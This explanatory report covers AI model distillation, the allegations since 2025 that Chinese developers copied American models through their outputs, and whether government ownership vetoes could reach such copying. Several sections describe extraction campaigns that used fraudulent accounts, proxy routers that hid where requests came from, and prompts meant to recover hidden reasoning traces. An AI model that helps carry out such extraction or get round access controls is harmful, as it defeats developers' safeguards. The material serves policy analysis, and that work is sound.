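# Copying an AI model through its outputs, and what it means for ownership vetoes

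## Distillation and ownership vetoes explained

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have used the technique for more than a decade, mostly to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. It became a political issue when American developers accused outsiders of using it to copy their models without permission. OpenAI made this accusation against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025.

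An ownership veto is a government's power to block a change in who owns or controls a company or its key assets. Governments use them to keep sensitive technology away from buyers they distrust. In 2026 American politicians and at least one AI company began to discuss government shareholdings in AI developers, which raised the question of what powers those shares would carry. Distillation complicates the answer because it can transfer some of a model's abilities to another company without a sale.

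### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers.

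The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one token. The probabilities contain much more information than the pick. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) illustrates this with image recognition. A model may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. These small probabilities show which categories the teacher treats as similar, and a student trained on them learns those similarities along with the right answers.

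Hinton and colleagues, then at Google, called these probabilities "soft targets". They raised a setting called temperature, which flattens the teacher's probabilities so that the small ones count for more in training. They tried the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74.

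The researchers then removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single number that had made the student answer "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

An outsider usually cannot use this recipe. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *SODA* that someone who wants to distil a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude can get only text from the API. They call this black-box distillation, in contrast to white-box distillation, where the trainer can see the teacher's probabilities.

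The standard black-box method comes from machine translation researchers who owned the large model they were copying and wanted a faster one. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had a large teacher translate the training sentences, kept the highest-scoring translation a search found for each, and trained a small student on the results as ordinary training data. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. They also trained other students on the teacher's word-by-word probabilities. The text-only student did better for English to German, and the two did about equally well for Thai to English. These translation systems were small by present standards, so the comparison provides little evidence about frontier models, but it does show that training without the probabilities need not make a student much worse.

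The quantity that text-only training tries to reduce, its loss, is short enough to write out. Let *x* be a prompt, *y* an answer from the teacher, and *q(y|x)* the probability that the student would give that same answer. (Chen and colleagues use *q* for the student in this way; Kim and Rush use it for the teacher.) The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in light of the ones before it:

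q(y|x) = q(y₁|x) × q(y₂|x, y₁) × q(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

The loss is the average of minus log *q(y|x)* over the *N* teacher answers that the distiller has collected:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log q(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Suppose the distiller sends the teacher the prompt "Capital of Peru?" four times, and the teacher replies "Lima" three times and "It is Lima" once. Before training, the student gives "Lima" a probability of 0.5. For the longer answer, it gives "It" 0.4, then "is" 0.5, then "Lima" 0.5, which multiply to 0.1. In natural logarithms, minus log 0.5 is 0.69 and minus log 0.1 is 2.30, so the loss, averaged over the four answers, is (3 × 0.69 + 2.30) ÷ 4, or about 1.1. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss. The lowest possible loss on these four answers is 0.56, which the student reaches when it gives "Lima" 0.75 and "It is Lima" 0.25.

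Those are the teacher's own frequencies. The distiller never saw a probability, but the student can still estimate them because repeated answers reveal how often the teacher gives each one. In the general form given by Kim and Rush, the average loss over answers drawn at random from the teacher estimates the loss against the teacher's full distribution of answers. A distiller with enough answers can therefore make up for some of what the API hides, but not all of it, since a reply as improbable as the carrot will almost never turn up in a sample. In practice, a distiller would also spread the queries over many different prompts and rely on the student to generalise between them.

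A known weakness of this method is that the student trains only on continuing the teacher's text but must continue its own text in use, where an early mistake can throw off everything after it. The student is also trained only on good answers, so it gets no practice at avoiding its own bad ones. Chen and colleagues address this by recording the student's answers before training, then training it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. This requires nothing from the teacher beyond the text the distiller already has.

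A distiller can also use a teacher for more than imitation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes several other uses. The teacher can create new practice problems or remove errors from a training set. It can also grade the student's attempts, and the grades then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Distillers also value reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, so many American developers now hide them from customers.

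### Ordinary distillation and the disputed kind

Most distillation is everyday engineering. CNAS gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions and released their weights. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distilling its models into custom ones. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used distillation in developing its open model Olmo 3. The disputed kind differs in being done without permission, so one customer can breach its contract by using the same prompts and training code that another customer uses as part of a product feature.

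Copying an AI model through its outputs has no agreed name. CNAS prefers "adversarial distillation", which it defines as large-scale extraction of capabilities, through unauthorised access, for a foreign adversary or for entities under an adversary's jurisdiction or direction. That definition excludes an American start-up that breaks the same terms of service in the same way for itself. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in April 2026, uses "model extraction attacks" in its text and "theft" in its title. Others say "distillation attacks".

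The labels for copying a model through its outputs carry different assumptions. "Theft" and "extraction" suggest that the owner has lost something, but the developer still has its model, and the distiller has a different one that behaves somewhat like it. "Attack" is borrowed from computer security and suggests a break-in, but a distiller may have used an account that works as designed. "Unauthorised distillation" means distillation against the teacher's terms of service, and doesn't imply how serious the act is or who committed it.

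### What an ownership veto is

A government can hold an ownership veto through a law that requires official approval for certain purchases, or through a share in the company that carries veto rights, which most shares do not.

Ordinary equity entitles its holder to a share of the profits and to votes in proportion to the holding, so a small shareholder who objects to a merger can be outvoted. In 2025 the US government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for about 9.9% of its common stock and, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, received no seat on the board. A government that wants to stop a decision with ordinary shares has to gather enough votes, which can be expensive. According to R Street, a free-market think tank, France did this at the carmaker Renault in 2015. The state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its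 holding temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and combined the extra shares with the double votes that French law gives long-term shareholders to defeat a resolution the board supported.

A special share, or golden share, makes such purchases unnecessary. It requires the company to get a government's consent for a list of decisions, whatever the government's economic stake. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* mentions that the US government acquired one in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. R Street reports that the Trump administration has since used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Nobody was trying to buy that plant, so consent rights can extend well beyond ownership.

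Commentators use the term "golden share" loosely. R Street applies it to any partial government stake, including the Renault holding. The difference matters here because a government with 5% of the ordinary shares and no consent rights has no veto.

Two events trigger most ownership vetoes: a change of control and an asset transfer. A change of control happens when a different person or group gains the power to direct the company, for example by buying most of the votes or winning the right to appoint most of the board, though the exact threshold depends on the document. In an asset transfer, the company keeps its owners but hands over something it owns, such as a factory, a patent or, for an AI developer, a copy of its weights. If a foreign firm buys 60% of an American developer's voting shares, control changes, even though the weights can stay on the same servers. Buying a copy of the weights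 instead would be an asset transfer and would leave the developer's shareholders unchanged. A licence to use the weights is a borderline case, and whether it needs consent depends on how the document defines a transfer.

### Where government stakes in AI developers stand

The US government has become a frequent investor. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals for shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later) since Donald Trump's second term began, in fields such as chips, critical minerals and quantum computing. As of early October 2026, stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic had only been discussed.

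OpenAI's own proposal is the most modest. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company might give the government a 5% stake, with the aim of getting other AI labs to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the Intel purchase had relied on a semiconductor law. OpenAI says the plan would share the profits of AI with the public, but some investors dismissed it to Axios as a publicity exercise. Axios mentions no veto or consent rights in the plan. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that CoinGape says OpenAI is seeking, a 5% stake would be worth about $70 billion, but with one vote per share the government would still lose by 95 to 5 if the other shareholders voted against it.

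Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something much larger in his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in stock, that would give a public fund half of each company. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. For example, a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, so the government would hold 100 of 200, according to American Action Forum, a critic of the bill. The tax would cover every class of share and any stock the company issued later, so the public stake would stay at half.

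This bill includes a power to block company decisions. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, a seven-member commission would use the fund's voting shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people". The commission would also place representatives on each company's board. With half the votes, the fund could defeat any resolution that needs a majority, which would normally include a merger or a sale of the whole company. That amounts to a veto in practice, though it comes from the size of the holding. Neither the release nor American Action Forum's reading of the bill describes a special share or a list of decisions that need consent.

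Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In an interview that TIME published on 1 October, he ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories. When asked why the government had not taken shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company. Trump gave no terms, but a stake like the one in Intel would give the government stock without a board seat or a veto.

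Suppose the government obtained a special share in a leading developer, with a right of consent over every change of control and every transfer of weights. It could block a foreign buyer by refusing consent before the deal closed. A distiller, however, needs only the model's answers, which it can collect by opening one account or a few thousand, sending prompts and saving the responses. This doesn't change the developer's shareholders or move its weights, so it doesn't require the government's consent. A competitor could therefore gain some of the model's capability without a transaction that the veto covers. This conclusion is an inference from how the two mechanisms work, because the debates over government stakes and over distillation have largely been separate.

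## What has been alleged since 2025, and the evidence shown

American developers and officials have accused at least six Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation. These accusations usually combine three claims: that a company collected a model's outputs, that it trained its own model on them, and that this training explains why its model is good. A developer can see collection in its own records of accounts and prompts, but showing that the company trained on the outputs requires the training data, which the accused company holds. Showing that the outputs explain its model's strength would require a comparison with a version trained without them. Nearly everything the accusers have published concerns collection.

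### OpenAI's accusation of January 2025

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version of V3 trained to reason step by step, in January 2025. R1 was much cheaper than its American rivals, and US technology stocks fell sharply. By the end of January, OpenAI had told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation. In a written statement quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), OpenAI said more cautiously that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models".

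In a second report, Data Center Dynamics, citing Bloomberg, said that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had detected large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024. Microsoft believed the accounts were affiliated with DeepSeek, according to the report. The timing is consistent with this, since DeepSeek was about to release both models. But any heavy user of an API sends many prompts and saves many answers, so the volume alone doesn't show what the data was for. OpenAI offered no proof at the time.

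David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, went further than OpenAI had, telling Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He didn't describe the evidence, and OpenAI declined to give details when Fortune asked, according to Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*. Nolan notes that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without DeepSeek's internal data. She adds that if DeepSeek did distill a model, it was probably OpenAI's o1, one of the few reasoning models available before R1. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but the step-by-step answers they could see might have been enough to help train a rival.

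### DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, attribute the model's reasoning to trial and error. They started with V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only learned to continue text, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. In simplified form, a correct attempt earned a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The training then used each attempt's advantage, which measures how it did compared with the rest of its group:

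A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, calculated without any other model's answers. Training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely and those like the wrong ones less likely.

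Guo and colleagues called the resulting model R1-Zero. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on thousands of written examples before starting the trial and error. R1 scored 79.8%. By this account, R1-Zero came close to R1's score without any such examples, which is strong evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy o1 to reach this level in mathematics. R1-Zero's score doesn't show what R1's examples contained. Outsiders can download R1-Zero and test it, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's account of how it was trained.

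R1 was much better than R1-Zero at some other tasks. On Arena-Hard, which tests how well a model handles general requests from users, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and R1 scored 92.3. DeepSeek trained R1 on a first set of examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained it on a mixture of reasoning and general material, and then applied more reinforcement learning. If another company's outputs did help R1, they are more likely to have helped with these general skills than with the mathematics.

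Trial and error also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a reviewer of the paper, similarly said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method works if the right answer is already among the model's 15 or so most probable answers. V3-Base was a strong starting model, better than OpenAI's GPT-4o on the reasoning problems, so the data it was trained on matters too.

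In the revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers write that they trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, and that they didn't intentionally include OpenAI output in the final phase of this training. They acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. In that case, some of OpenAI's capability would have reached DeepSeek through text that other people had posted online, without DeepSeek needing an OpenAI account.

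When the referees asked about distillation, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

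Both judgements concern whether DeepSeek needed OpenAI's reasoning, and the denial is about as narrow. It doesn't cover answers without reasoning, outputs from other American developers, or the use of an American model to grade R1's attempts. DeepSeek also trained R1 on some of V3's fine-tuning data, the example answers that had turned V3-Base into a chatbot. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* concludes that the company has not fully disclosed how it acquired the data it used to get from V3 to R1. DeepSeek has given a credible explanation of R1's reasoning that doesn't depend on OpenAI, but it hasn't shown that R1's training data was free of OpenAI's outputs.

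### The reports of February 2026

OpenAI, which a year earlier had said it was "reviewing indications", made firmer allegations on 12 February 2026 in a letter to the House committee on competition with China. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI wrote that it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access US AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". The Taipei Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, quotes OpenAI's complaint about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

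These statements are more specific than those of January 2025, because they link the accounts to employees and describe software written to collect the outputs. They also give a reason for the collection, but the passages that Reuters and Bloomberg quoted include no account records, dates or volumes, and they don't identify a DeepSeek model that trained on the outputs. Some policy advocates have named a model themselves. In written testimony to the same committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited DeepSeek's paper for its use of "external data", a phrase that could describe almost any training set.

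Google also published a report on distillation that month. According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Lawfare's summary doesn't identify who sent them, though Mahmood lists Google among the companies that have accused Chinese firms. The count is much smaller than Anthropic's, and it doesn't show what happened to the answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, makes the most detailed allegation. It accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), and over 150,000 (less than 1% of the total) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

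Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. For DeepSeek, it described accounts with identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods, and said it had traced them to specific researchers. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans.

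Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the accused companies would have broken its rules by using it for any purpose. Many of the accounts belonged to proxy services, which resell access to American models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic's count of exchanges therefore depends on how well it told the two apart. It looked for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, but published only an approximation of one such prompt. Nobody outside the company can check the count from the post, although Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities.

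Anthropic inferred from the companies' requests that they were gathering training material. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce the kind of reasoning trace that developers now hide. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. These requests are good evidence of intent to train, because it is hard to think of another reason to make them in bulk.

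The inference is weaker for MiniMax, which accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic said that MiniMax targeted coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company collecting training data would want the newest model, but so would one whose programmers used Claude for daily work. American agencies later alleged that MiniMax did both. If some of its 13 million exchanges were ordinary programming, the amount of training data would be smaller than the reported total.

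Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could follow the process from data collection to launch. But it published no comparison of the finished model with Claude, or with a model trained without Claude's answers. It still wrote that the three laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Anthropic has a stake in this conclusion because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In the same post, it argued that without this explanation, Chinese progress would look like proof that the restrictions don't work.

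### From the White House memo to the joint advisory

The White House took up the accusations in April 2026. In a memo to federal agencies, its Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, including Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but named no companies, according to Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models*. The office wrote that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear to perform comparably on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost.

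In June, Anthropic added Alibaba to the companies it accused, again alleging thousands of fraudulent accounts. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and the American models each had allegedly distilled. They put the total at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government likely knew. The Z.AI entry below follows the summary in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

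| Company | Alleged period | American models named | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4o for Kimi K2, Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation |
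| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several Claude and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning and software engineering in M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Several Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies went further than the developers' reports by matching named teacher models to named student models, but they did not publish the records behind those matches. Their account includes details that would be hard to learn from an American developer's logs alone, such as how the Chinese companies check whether a provider has begun to degrade its answers. The agencies may therefore have had other sources, and their account could be stronger than the published evidence suggests. Readers outside government can check it only for consistency.

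The DeepSeek entry fails part of that test. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, all too late to have helped train the original V3 or R1. Of the 12 American models on the list, at most three existed early enough: GPT-4, GPT-4o and one that the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini", presumably GPT-4o mini.

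Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain some of this. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, dates an updated R1 to June 2025 in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). It adds that some AI developers soon claimed DeepSeek had copied from Gemini. DeepSeek could have trained the updated R1 on outputs from the Gemini 2.5 previews and Claude 3.7 on the agencies' list, but the update came out before Grok 4 and GPT-5. DeepSeek also kept the V3 name for later models, releasing V3.1 in August 2025 and V3.2 in December. All 12 American models were available before V3.2.

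The agencies may therefore have used "R1" and "V3" as names for whole families of models. The entry for MiniMax suggests the same, since MiniMax released its first M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Even so, the period given for DeepSeek doesn't fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, so DeepSeek can't have distilled it by mid-2025, and either the period or the list of models is wrong.

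Moonshot's list has smaller faults. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for one Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, so Moonshot could have used it without an OpenAI account. Because of these mistakes, an entry on the list isn't enough to prove that a particular model was trained on another's outputs. They don't show that the campaigns were invented, and Anthropic had already accused four of the six companies itself.

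The errors matter most for the original R1, the model that started the dispute. The agencies' list leaves out o1, the most likely source if R1's reasoning was copied. The listed models that existed early enough for DeepSeek to use were not reasoning models like o1, and would have been poor sources for R1's long, self-correcting reasoning. The list is therefore consistent with DeepSeek's claim that R1 learned its reasoning by trial and error, though DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4o's answers for other skills.

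The agencies made the strongest claim of any accuser about the importance of distillation. They called it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that a company thought the outputs were worth collecting, but not how much they improved its model. A few billion tokens would be well under 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3-Base, yet a much smaller number of well-chosen examples can matter a great deal in fine-tuning.

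The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. Data Center Dynamics had already noted in January 2025 that the figure covered a single training run and assumed rented chips. It would therefore understate the cost of developing V3 even if DeepSeek had never used an American model.

The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusations. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, called them a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). He also objected to politicising technology, but in the parts of his statement that Shepard quotes, he doesn't say whether the six companies had collected outputs from American models or trained on them. The companies did not immediately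 respond to requests for comment.

### Documents and admissions from the developers

The best evidence that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models comes from their own publications. In November 2026 Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, in an article that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Some companies had built software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the training material.

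One of the papers, from November 2024, predates OpenAI's first accusation. In it, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on them. So at least one Chinese group was openly training on o1's answers before R1 came out. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

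Alibaba's own researchers published a similar account in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the answers, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. Alibaba's researchers have therefore documented both collection and training, but this doesn't confirm the agencies' specific allegation, which concerns Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. In a third paper, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several AI agents to help train a smaller model to do the same job. None of the three institutions responded to Reuters.

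These papers describe limited projects that improved particular skills, but they don't show that a leading Chinese model owes its overall strength to an American one. The practice isn't confined to China. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI has said that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Mahmood lists xAI among the companies that have accused Chinese firms of distilling their models.

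Reuters also described an exchange that neither government had made public. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials complained to Chinese regulators about developers collecting the output of American models, and warned that some of this could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that did amount to such theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official familiar with the talks. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of training data begins, one person told Reuters.

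Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but Reuters found that they don't instruct companies to distil American models. The agencies claim that Beijing likely knew of the campaigns. It could have known about them and promoted distillation without directing companies to use it on foreign models.

The remaining disagreement is about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. The American official said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To settle the question for a particular model, someone would have to retrain it without the American models' answers and measure how much worse it performed. The model's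 developer is best placed to do that, but an accused company has little reason to publish the result.

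## Two views of what copying through outputs does to an ownership veto

None of the accusations against the six Chinese companies involves a purchase of shares or weights, so whether a government could have used an ownership veto against them depends on how the veto is worded. Examples of such vetoes appear in the American rules on foreign investment, a British statute, and the articles of a company in which the British government holds a special share. None of the three texts mentions distillation, so any conclusion about how they apply to it is an inference from their wording.

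The test case for both views is a foreign AI company that pays for API access, saves the answers and trains its own model on them.

### The American rules on foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can act only on a "covered transaction". The US Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) lists four kinds: a deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business, certain smaller investments, a change in an existing investor's rights, and an arrangement meant to evade the law.

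The Treasury defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a company, such as selling its main assets, closing a research facility or appointing senior managers. A foreign company can have this power without owning a majority of the shares, for example through a contract. But an API contract gives the customer no say in these matters.

Some of the Treasury's worked examples come close to the distiller's case. In one, a foreign company contracts to buy an American manufacturer's entire annual output of armoured personnel carriers. In another, it seeks a licence to build the vehicles with the manufacturer's technology. The Treasury counts neither as a control transaction, because the foreign company would have to take over the business itself, including the factories, customer lists, technology and staff. If buying every vehicle a company makes doesn't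 give a customer control of the company, buying some of a model's answers doesn't give a customer control of the model's developer.

In another example, a foreign company that buys only proprietary software has not made a control transaction, because software alone isn't a business. The purchase would be a control transaction if it also included the seller's customer lists, trademarks and internet domains. A model's weights resemble software more than they resemble a business, so a foreign company might be able to buy a copy of them without triggering this part of the rules. Distillation may therefore not be the only gap in an ownership veto, though export controls could still stop the sale of the weights.

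The rules on smaller investments look more promising, because they deal with access to knowledge. They apply to American companies that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review a foreign investment in such a company if it gives the investor a board seat, a say in certain decisions, or access to unpublished technical information needed to develop or produce a critical technology. The stake can be small. Two examples involve 4% holdings, one with the right to observe board meetings and the other with access to the source code of a pipeline control system.

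CFIUS couldn't review a foreign company that bought no shares in a developer and only collected 13 million answers from its model. The Treasury defines an investment as "the acquisition of equity interest", and an API customer acquires none. This would be true even if, as a government lawyer might argue, a distiller who reconstructs hidden reasoning traces has gained access to unpublished technical information. If the same company bought 4% of the developer and saw its source code, CFIUS could review it, provided the developer's technology counted as critical, which depends largely on the export control lists.

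A change in rights counts only if the foreign company already has an investment. If a shareholder with no special privileges later received a developer's unpublished training methods, CFIUS might be able to review the change. Buying API access on the same terms as other customers probably wouldn't qualify, and the accusations don't describe the distillers as shareholders.

That leaves evasion, which has the broadest wording. It covers any "transaction, transfer, agreement, or arrangement" whose structure is "designed or intended to evade or circumvent" the law on foreign investment. In the Treasury's examples, a foreign company secretly gives money to an American, who buys shares on its behalf. A distiller who uses a proxy service is also hiding, but from the developer, whose own rules would exclude it. CFIUS would have had nothing to review if the distiller had bought API access openly,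 so using a false name doesn't evade a review. The clause could apply if a developer and a foreign company disguised a takeover as a series of service contracts, but that would require the developer's cooperation.

### The British Act and whether an API contract counts

The UK's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* reaches further because it covers assets as well as companies. The government can "call in" a deal for review when it reasonably suspects that a trigger event may create a risk to national security. A trigger event happens when someone gains control of a qualifying asset or a qualifying entity, for example by raising a shareholding in the entity above 25%. Under section 7, qualifying assets include "ideas, information or techniques which have industrial, commercial or other economic value", such as software, algorithms, databases and trade secrets.

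An AI model easily fits this description, even if it isn't British. Section 7 requires only that the asset be used in connection with activities in the UK or with the supply of goods or services to people there, so an American model with British customers would qualify.

Control of an asset under section 9 is much weaker than control in the ordinary sense. A person only has to gain a right or interest "in, or in relation to, the asset" that allows them to use it, or to use it more than before. They don't need to own the asset, hold a copy of it or be able to stop anyone else from using it.

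An API contract arguably counts under these definitions. The model is a qualifying asset, the contract gives the customer a right in relation to it, and that right lets the customer use it. Section 11 exempts individuals who buy for purposes mainly outside their trade, business or craft. That covers someone who uses a chatbot at home, but not a company that buys API access for commercial reasons.

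The British government's guidance for universities and research organisations, *National Security and Investment Act* (updated May 2024), supports this reading. It gives the example of a company that takes a non-exclusive licence to a university's intellectual property. The company gains control of a qualifying asset even though other companies could hold the same licence. In another example, a research centre gains control of a partner's laboratory equipment and software because it can now use them.

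A court could still distinguish an API contract from a licence. A software licensee usually runs the software itself, whereas an API customer asks the developer to run the model and receives the result. The customer has arguably bought a service without gaining any right over the model. But Parliament's words "in relation to" are wide enough to leave the point uncertain.

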